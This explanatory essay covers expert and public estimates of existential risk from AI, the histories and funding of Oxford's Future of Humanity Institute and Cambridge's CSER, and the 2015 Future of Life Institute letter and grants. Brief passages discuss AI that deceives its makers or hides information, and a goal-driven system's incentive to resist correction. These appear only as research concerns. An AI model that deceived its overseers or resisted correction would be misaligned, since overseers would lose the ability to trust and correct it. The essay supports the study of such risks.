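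Experts' estimates of AI risk depend as much on the size of the disaster they are asked about as on which experts are asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a panel questioned in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The same experts thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's population was about five times as likely if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly. In the rapid case, they attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some doubted that a disaster would get that far, because smaller ones would frighten governments into acting first. In a separate study described by MIT Sloan, 272 international experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels that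 standard safety rules tolerate. None of these results is a probability of extinction, although they could easily be mistaken for one in a headline.

### How one researcher can give both answers

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similar. The following June, UCL asked for the one thing that worried them most. Because the questions differ, a researcher could mention extinction in one survey and not the other without having changed her mind. For example, someone who trains software to find tumours in medical scans might think about machines much cleverer than people and answer 5% in the first survey, then write "misinformation" in the second because she had just seen her uncle share a fake video of a politician.

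Her answer might still need explaining. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anybody attributes to fake videos. If people worried in proportion to expected deaths, she and nearly everyone else who gave 5% would have named extinction.

Researchers may worry more about misinformation than extinction because misinformation already exists, whereas extinction depends on systems that nobody had built in 2024. They may also believe that the danger is decades away, or that they can do nothing about it if they specialize in, say, medical scans. Or a 5% estimate may not mean what a 5% risk means elsewhere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes this point about the higher estimates common in AI companies: among researchers, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent,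 but hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. If the 5% is similar shorthand, the 3% is the better guide to what researchers care about. If they mean it literally, they worry far less than their own estimate warrants, and the 3% shows how easily people can hold an alarming belief without acting on it.

Majorities of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian rulers and worsening inequality. Sixty-eight per cent thought that good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

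AI scientists seem more likely than the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which 41% held this view, compared with 21% of the public.

### Signs of change since 2024

More recent evidence suggests that researchers have grown more worried, though nobody seems to have repeated UCL's question. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. UCL's survey mostly missed such people, since more than three quarters of its respondents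 worked in universities. But the number of signatures does not show what share of the companies' staff signed, and the statement does not mention extinction.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers, like the public, may want a slowdown without fearing extinction, but the result is some evidence against the idea that only a few per cent of the field is seriously concerned. The subject has also entered ordinary academic venues. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, included a workshop on self-improving AI in its 2026 programme.

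### Counting papers

In 2013 Bostrom complained that academics neglected human extinction. He noted that a search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications, returned about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 for "human extinction". Searching for that phrase could miss relevant papers that don't use it, such as those on nuclear winter or on keeping control of a superintelligent machine.

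Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods repeated the search in March 2020 for their book *Calamity Theory*. Scopus had only slightly more papers on human extinction than before, and 7,166 on genocide. JSTOR, another database, returned 66,809 results for "human extinction" and 43,926 for genocide. This is probably partly because Scopus normally searches titles, abstracts and keywords, while JSTOR searches the full text of articles, so an article about how humans hunted mammoths to extinction could count. Human extinction therefore looks like either a neglected subject or a popular one, depending on the database. Neither search was specific to AI.

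The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge compiles a "living bibliography" without relying on a search for a particular phrase. People read abstracts and decide whether each paper is relevant to existential or global catastrophic risk, and software trained on their decisions then picks out likely candidates among new papers. This method can find a paper on engineered viruses that never mentions extinction. But the bibliography covers asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics as well as AI, so its growth need not mean growth in work on AI. It also draws on Scopus, while AI researchers publish much of their work first as preprints and companies often release theirs as technical reports.

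In 2024, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022, or some 30,000 articles, concerned safety. That is a rough upper limit on the share of AI papers about existential risk, since AI safety research covers all serious harms from AI.

The true share must be much lower, judging by *AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, they found a great deal of work on practical faults in current systems, such as image recognition that fails when someone tampers slightly with a picture. They argued that equating safety with existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt existential risk, and misleads the public about what the field does.

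Labels and keywords are a poor guide to whether a paper bears on existential risk. Suppose a team invents a test that reveals when a language model is hiding information from its users, and the abstract describes it as a contribution to "reliability". A search for "extinction" would miss the paper, though the test might help to catch a system that was deceiving its makers. The Emerging Technology Observatory would presumably count it as AI safety research, along with a paper on helping driverless cars to recognise stop signs in the rain. Measuring how much research bears on existential risk would require judging the contents of each paper, and reasonable judges would disagree.

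AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own communities. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community, where existential risk is a recognised subject, or the ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. A survey or review that draws mainly on one community will give a very different impression of how much academics care about extinction than one that draws mainly on the other.

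The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, before the warnings of 2023 and nearly all of it before ChatGPT. AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, so safety papers remained a small share of it. A further rise in safety papers after 2023 would therefore be weak evidence that the warnings had changed what researchers study, unless it clearly outpaced both the earlier trend and the growth of the whole field. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, researchers broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority than it had.

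### Is the public more preoccupied with extinction than researchers are?

Existential risk is probably more prominent in public discussion than in research, judging by the volume of writing. Warnings of extinction made front pages in 2023 and 2026, while at most about one in fifty AI papers in the years before dealt with safety of any kind. The public is also more pessimistic than researchers about AI in general. In UCL's survey, 9% of researchers said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of Britons in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. More than a third of those Britons did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

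The 3% figure is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast it with the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy, but they did not count news stories or ask the public the same open question. When asked to pick AI's likely negative effects from a list, researchers and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Ordinary people may well be no more likely than researchers to name extinction as their greatest worry about AI. Very few Americans mentioned AI when Pew asked what candidates should discuss.

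Researchers don't appear much less worried than the public when a survey question names the danger. Between 38% and 51% of them gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, and 37% of Americans in the Public First poll called the risk to humanity significant or almost certain. The scales differ, so these figures don't show that researchers are more worried, but they also don't support the idea that only outsiders take the risk seriously. The two groups also have similar views on the pace of development. More than half of the researchers in the survey that Sandle reports wanted to slow or stop frontier AI, and 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

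In surveys of researchers eight months apart, 3% seemed concerned when asked about their greatest worry, compared with between 38% and 51% when asked for a probability. This more than tenfold difference is far larger than any difference between researchers and the public on a comparable question. Wording therefore probably explains most of the apparent gap between the two groups. Timing probably explains some of the rest, since commentators in 2026 compared researchers' worries from 2024 with much newer headlines. Measuring the remaining gap would require asking the public UCL's question and researchers the Existential Risk Observatory's question in the same month.

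## Two university research centres: Oxford from 2005 to 2024 and Cambridge since 2012

Much of the early academic work on existential risk came from two small university centres. They began it when the public had barely heard of the idea, so public attention does not explain how either centre started. Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with enough money for three years, and it lasted nearly nineteen. Public attention did not prevent Oxford from closing it on 16 April 2024, less than six months after the British government held a summit on dangers that FHI had studied for years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge dates from 2012 and was still open in 2026.

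### Who paid for FHI

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid to start FHI. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats a staff legend that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though the details are hazy.

Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006, warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years FHI employed only three researchers besides Bostrom. They took on a European Union project about the ethics of human enhancement, and by July 2007 the institute had produced 40 journal papers and five books. Some of this work had little to do with humanity's survival, but it brought in money. Later, the reinsurance company Amlin paid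 FHI to study whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might fail together.

AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). After that book's success, much more money arrived. Sandberg's figures for the main funders are as follows:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
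|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School (James Martin's gift) | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 and 2018 | £14.9 million |

The first three rows total about £4.2 million over a decade. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave more than three times as much in two grants. FHI grew to around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

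Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had too few administrators to handle the appointments and by 2020 had frozen hiring. Counting grants would therefore overstate how much research they paid for.

### Identifying dangers and reducing them

FHI was better at identifying dangers, and at showing how people misjudge them, than at recommending what to do about them. One calculation concerned extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the chance of extinction in any year is r, the chance of surviving T years is roughly e^(−rT). Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If r were one in 10,000, their chance of lasting that long would have been e^(−20), or about two in a billion, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. This reasoning is open to bias, because nobody would be around to do the calculation if humans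 had died out. FHI researchers worked on correcting for this bias, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall still concluded that natural risks are small compared with those that people create. Their result is a reason to study technology, but it does not show that AI in particular is dangerous.

Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand worked on a different problem, the reliability of very small probabilities. The chance of a disaster has two parts:

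P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet, and one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 when the calculation is wrong, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. Sandberg reports that the three found earlier safety analyses of accelerators somewhat flawed on these grounds. The same reasoning undermines any claim that the probability of an AI disaster is tiny if that claim rests on a single argument.

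Other ideas came closer to advice. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous result is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The three recommended that people in this position defer to the group or, preferably, coordinate their decisions through institutions, which others would have to build.

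Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defended the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, good or bad. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. They and later colleagues looked for ways to build systems that people can interrupt, that accept correction, or that learn what people value by watching them. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI best known for his work on nanotechnology, did not share Bostrom's picture of the danger. He argued in 2019 that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised services rather than from a single agent with goals of its own.

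In a more striking example of research that people went on to use, Ough describes how Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and every major language model now depends on it. It is hard to say how much credit FHI deserves, since Leike did this work after he left. The method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which probably sped up the development of the technology that FHI worried about.

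### Why Oxford closed it

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy. The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The university told Ough that it had decided to close the institute after considering, as it regularly does, the best structures for its research. It acknowledged FHI's contribution and said it expected other Oxford researchers to continue the work. Bostrom says he was given a different reason, a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI.

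Former FHI staff describe a long quarrel with the Faculty over administration. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account still took reading and writing 308 emails. Staff turned that amount of work into a unit, which they called "the Oxford". Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with companies, but the Faculty was used to hiring slowly, such as replacing a specialist in ancient philosophy once in 40 years.

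But some of the same people also blame FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote to Bostrom criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg accepts that FHI invested too little in university politics. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a comparison of Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

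In January 2023 a critic found a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996. Bostrom published it himself with an apology, which some of his own staff thought insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated, then concluded in August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said the affair had nothing to do with FHI's closure. The affair cannot have caused the hiring freeze, which began more than two years earlier, but it can't have helped FHI's reputation in its last year.

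The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty as FHI and also studied humanity's long-term future. Ough notes that it was still running when he wrote in November 2024, and describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship. Its survival to that point suggests that the subject alone did not cause FHI's closure. Size, style and management probably mattered more.

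FHI grew while few people were paying attention and closed soon after governments had begun to take its subject seriously. This is the opposite of the pattern Anthony Downs expected, in which institutions founded during a burst of public interest outlive it.

### Cambridge and two other centres

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Price was a professor of philosophy, Rees was then the Astronomer Royal, and Tallinn had helped to create Skype. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to become its first executive director. The centre's concerns always extended beyond AI. When Physics Today (2026) asked Rees for his worst nightmare, he named an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of the networks that carry electricity and the internet.

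According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, three years after the centre was founded. The team later grew to fourteen full-time staff, who work on biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the general problem of managing extreme technological risk. The centre has held more than thirty workshops. Its main example of influence on policy is a set of workshops at the Vatican that contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change, which may be a real achievement but is unrelated to AI.

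CSER also launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016, with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. The centre studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, including effects that people already feel. The trust is an old charity that funds research in most academic subjects, so its support did not depend on a donor's fear of extinction.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in the same year, has a narrower focus than any of these. Russell's group tries to design machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask, or to let someone switch them off. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. Because the center is part of the computer science community, its doctoral students can publish at the usual conferences and find ordinary jobs in the field. A philosopher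 who had spent three years at FHI estimating the chance of human extinction had far fewer job options.

By 2026 CSER was one of three research centres listed by the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge set up in 2023. The others are the Leverhulme Centre and a Centre for Human-Inspired AI, and the Institute also runs master's and doctoral programmes. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists among the members an assistant professor in global risk and resilience who specialises in health security, a more ordinary academic post than most at FHI. None of the six news items on the Institute's front page in September 2026 had existential risk in its headline. A front page is weak evidence of what people are researching, but CSER seems to be secure within a broader programme on technology and society, and existential risk is less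 conspicuous there than it was at FHI.

### From a workshop to a company's decision

In 2017 FHI held a workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI. A year later 26 authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led the work, and the other authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI.

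*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* looked only about five years ahead and considered digital, physical and political security. AI might automate hacking, guide drones in attacks, or help with surveillance and faked videos. In each area, the report forecast that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, make some new ones possible and let attackers target victims more precisely. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers think about misuse before publishing. It also suggested experimenting with how openly research is shared, for example by assessing a paper's risks in advance or sharing some results only with selected groups.

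In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. Larger versions followed in stages until November, when the company released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The people involved, as well as the timing, suggest a connection. Clark and Amodei were senior staff at OpenAI, and Brundage had moved there from FHI in 2018. But this overlap also weakens the claim that the report caused the decision, because Clark and Amodei may have brought the idea to the workshop rather than learned it there. OpenAI had also said in April 2018 that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. The workshop probably helped turn a general worry into a procedure. It is unknown whether the procedure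 prevented any harm, and two graduate students had built their own copy of the model by August 2019.

The report also contained little about existential risk as Bostrom defined it. Sandberg points out that FHI's work on AI mostly concerned systems that would be dangerous without any human malice. But the FHI research whose influence on a company's practice is easiest to trace dealt with hackers and propagandists, who were already harming people. Malicious use was also the most common concern when University College London surveyed ordinary AI researchers in 2024, six years after the report.

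### Advice to the British government

Sandberg names eight FHI researchers who spoke to the British parliament. Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015, and Ord advised the Secretary-General's office. Officials' willingness to listen shows that the researchers had standing, but listening required only a few hours of the officials' time.

A politician can also quote a researcher without adopting the researcher's priorities. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly in September 2021. Ord considers unaligned AI a much greater existential risk than climate change, but Johnson's speech was about climate change, ahead of a climate summit that Britain was hosting.

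*Future Proof* (2021) is a better test because it made specific requests. It had eleven authors, among them researchers from both FHI and CSER, and advised the government on how to prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI. It recommended making somebody at the centre of government responsible for such risks, as a chief risk officer is in a bank. Ord also proposed "three lines of defence", a model from the financial sector in which departments manage their own risks, a central office oversees them, and an independent body checks both. The Paymaster General, a minister, praised *Future Proof*. In December 2022 the government published a Resilience Framework that created a head of resilience.

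That post resembles what the researchers had asked for, and a new post is stronger evidence of influence than praise. But the new head had no independent body to check the work and was responsible for floods and power cuts as well as unfamiliar dangers. The pandemic is also a strong alternative explanation. Ministers had just seen the consequences of poor preparation, and a House of Lords committee had also called for a chief risk officer. In John Kingdon's terms, the pandemic opened a policy window and the researchers had a proposal ready. It would be a mistake to count the new post as a change in the priority Britain gave to AI.

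### What a university gives and what it costs

CSER's founders said openly that they wanted "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" and of its reputation. A university's name makes it easier for officials to take a strange subject seriously. FHI staff valued Oxford's name so much that they hesitated to leave even when the university was stifling them.

Peer review also helped FHI answer sceptics. When AI engineers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, FHI researchers began submitting papers to the engineers' own conferences, where sceptics could test their claims. Being part of a university also gave FHI access to students. It paid for doctoral scholarships from 2018 and attracted people from law, engineering, medicine and zoology.

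Being part of Oxford had considerable drawbacks. University rules made it nearly impossible for FHI to appoint a senior researcher from outside philosophy, and hard to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career. According to Sandberg, this sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Salaries had to fit Oxford's scales. Because dismissing someone was so difficult, FHI gave contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of those who held them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but it meant that most of those hired had to look for another job.

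Slow procedures did the most damage when events moved quickly. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI that advised officials from several governments. A philanthropist offered to pay to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a second wave. The expansion never happened because part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and accepting it proved too complicated for the university.

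University status did not give FHI financial independence either. In the early years, staff had to follow academic funders' tastes, which pulled them away from the questions they thought most important. Open Philanthropy's money came with few conditions and freed them from this, but made them dependent on a single foundation. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's grants at over $20 million by July 2022, compared with nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but according to the staff the request was badly received. Donors can also affect a centre's reputation. The first sentence of the Oxford Times report on the closure described FHI as an institute that had received money from Elon Musk.

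### A small circle of funders and one outlook

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the two centres, in *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. They argued that the field rested on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines enthusiasm for transforming human beings through technology, a utilitarian concern for the total amount of happiness, and the view that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp thought it wrong for such a small group to decide which risks humanity should run. They also feared that the approach could itself be dangerous, for instance if it led people to justify mass surveillance to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted researchers to separate two questions that Bostrom's definition combines: how humanity might die out, and what kind of future would fulfil its potential. They also wanted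 wider funding and more democratic ways of choosing priorities. Cremer later wrote that some senior colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear of offending donors.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) focus on how the field produces its beliefs. They describe overlapping groups that grew out of research on existential risk and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Members meet on the same web forums, get careers advice from the same organisations, circulate one another's forecasts and enter prize competitions funded by like-minded donors. Each activity lends credibility to the others. As members take jobs in companies, universities and government, an official may hear the same view from three advisers and mistake it for agreement between independent experts.

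Martin's money made up about 60% of the income from FHI's main early funders, and Open Philanthropy was the dominant funder from 2017. Sandberg says that effective altruism influenced how FHI chose its topics. In 2021 FHI moved into the same building as the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022 the movement's biggest new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was found to have defrauded his customers, and the scandal hurt the reputations of both the movement and FHI. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* lists over $200,000 that CSER had received by June 2022 from the fund of Tallinn, one of the centre's founders.

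Defenders of the field reply that extinction would also kill everyone now alive. In *The Precipice*, Ord also appeals to what people owe to earlier generations and to the virtues of a civilisation that takes care of itself. These are good answers to the charge that only one philosophy can justify the work, but they don't show that different people would choose the same topics. A grandmother in Lagos who wanted to protect her family from catastrophe might put more money into pandemic research and less into the physics of settling other galaxies, which FHI also studied.

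Defenders reply that ordinary academic funders had little interest in the subject before 2015, so without a few rich donors there would often have been no research at all. That was true of FHI's early years, but the argument is weaker for the later period, when donors could have paid more critics. Public and general-purpose funders did contribute, including €2 million from the European Research Council and £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Criticism did not always end a career, since Kemp was still on the Centre for Science and Policy's list of CSER members in 2026, but a single case cannot show how many younger researchers kept quiet.

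The complaint about closed circles applies to AI ethics as well, since Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers both collaborate mostly within their own communities. But a few donors with similar views funded much more of the work on safety than of the work on ethics.

### Where the work has gone

According to FHI's closing statement, AI companies, government agencies, charities and specialised academic centres now pursue topics that FHI once struggled to sustain work on. FHI's largest team had already left by then. Allan Dafoe started it in 2017 as a programme on the governance of AI, and in 2021 it became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Several junior researchers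 went on secondment to government departments, and Britain later created an institute to test advanced models.

This evidence comes mostly from former staff, who have an interest in showing that FHI's influence outlasted it, and none of them counted how many people went where. But the general picture is probably right for technical research. Testing whether a new model deceives its users requires access to the model and more computing power than a philosophy department can buy, and companies and government institutes have both.

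Other questions have moved less easily. A company gains little from calculating natural extinction rates, and has a strong reason not to pay for research whose conclusion might be that the company should stop. Government institutes can be more independent of the companies, but ministers decide what the institutes study. Charities can study awkward questions, although many depend on the same donors as FHI did.

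Universities still study existential risk. A few years after CSER opened, the physicist Daniel Holz founded an Existential Risk Lab at the University of Chicago. By late 2024 Sandberg had joined a new research centre on long-term futures, and Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which was also founded with James Martin's gift.

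## The 2015 open letter and the first grants for AI safety research

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity in Boston, awarded about $6.7 million to 37 teams for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. It was the first competition of its kind. At the time, the older organisations in the field, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford, were each operating on about $1 million a year. All the money for the awards came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The awards followed months of headlines about machines taking over, but both funders had also been talking privately to the people involved before they gave the money.

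### From a book to a $10 million gift

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. In it, he extended his earlier warning about badly specified goals by arguing that AI might go quickly from human ability to far beyond it, and that nobody might then be able to stop it.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, and by autumn he was calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", a phrase Futurism repeated when it reported the grants. In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

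From 2 to 5 January 2015, the institute gathered 79 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both the institute and the Cambridge centre, paid for the meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept reporters out and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission. All three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped plan the programme, which covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

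The Future of Life Institute released its open letter on 11 January 2015. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Four days later Musk announced that he was giving the institute $10 million for research. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* says that seeing so many researchers agree moved him to give. That may explain the timing, but Musk was already concerned about AI. He had been warning about it for months, advised the Cambridge centre and had just spoken at the meeting.

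### A letter that sceptics could sign

The Future of Life Institute published the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter refers to "potential pitfalls" alongside the possible eradication of disease and poverty, but never mentions extinction. Its main demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is hard to oppose. A developer of driverless-car software could think superintelligence absurd and still sign because she wanted a car that could detect situations it couldn't handle.

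"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the letter, was worded just as cautiously. It began with economic effects such as unemployment, and much of the rest used terms that engineers already knew, such as verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validity (checking that such a system doesn't still do harm). Superintelligence came near the end, with a quotation from an earlier panel of AI scientists who were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but thought more research worthwhile.

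The signatories included Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became a prominent critic of the idea that AI threatens human survival. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also signed. The association's magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter. Young researchers who wanted to work on safety could now point to leaders of their field, whereas a year earlier they could have cited mainly philosophers and a few small charities.

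The wording was so broad that nobody could tell what the signatures meant. GiveWell, a charity evaluator then running Open Philanthropy as a joint project, wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that it was unclear whether signatories thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth studying. It argued that there was reason for concern either way. If they did, experts supported the research. If they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, so the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it. This reasoning is too convenient because it treats both agreement and indifference as reasons for funding. Some signatories may have considered the danger, dismissed it, and signed because they were interested in driverless cars.

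Newspapers and websites paid more attention to the danger than to the driverless cars. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that does not appear in the letter. Engadget's headline, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015), referred to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The largest grant went to Bostrom's institute, part of the Oxford Martin School. The school's website carried the news under the title *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

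Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, complained that the *Terminator* story distracted people from the real issues. The headlines described the letter poorly, but they reflected fairly well the fear of extinction that worried Musk and some of the organisers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to organise the meeting, wrote on the website Edge that machines with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems".

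The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts more than 1,000 articles that year featuring the institute or its members. The articles' effect on the public is unknown, because pollsters rarely asked about existential risk from AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, for instance, began only in December 2022. The events of 2015 are therefore mainly evidence of how attention among scientists and rich donors affects funding.

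### What the money bought

By the end of March the institute had received about 300 applications asking for a total of about $100 million, as the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported at the time. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and the institute announced the winners on 1 July. About one applicant in eight succeeded. The institute has given totals between $6.5 million and $7.1 million, but the 37 awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. They include the following:

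| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI strategy, run with Cambridge |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Machines that learn human values |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligence with human interests |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring values from imperfect human choices |
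| Tom Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Systems that notice unfamiliar situations |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 | The economic transition to AI |
| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $49,310 | AI Impacts, which later surveyed AI researchers |

Russell and Evans both worked on getting machines to learn what people want. Normally a programmer gives a learning system a reward, a number to maximise, and the system works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. Evans's project dealt with a flaw in this method, which usually assumes that people act in their own best interests. A system that assumes this could wrongly conclude that a student who leaves every essay until the night before likes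 working that way, which would make it a bad assistant.

Dietterich studied what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers never anticipated. His team wanted algorithms that could detect such a situation, act cautiously and ask a person for help. The algorithms would first rule out unsafe actions, then choose the most useful of the rest.

Fallenstein's group worked on a more abstract problem. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it, because the change would make things worse by the standards of its present goal. The group planned to build simple mathematical models of agents that lacked this incentive and would let their programmers correct them.

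Only Fallenstein's award and one other, worth $350,000 together, had "superintelligence" in the title. Counting titles understates the share of the money that went to existential risk, since Bostrom's centre alone received more than a fifth of the total. But many of the projects would have been useful even if superintelligence never arrived, including Dietterich's, whose methods could help a delivery robot.

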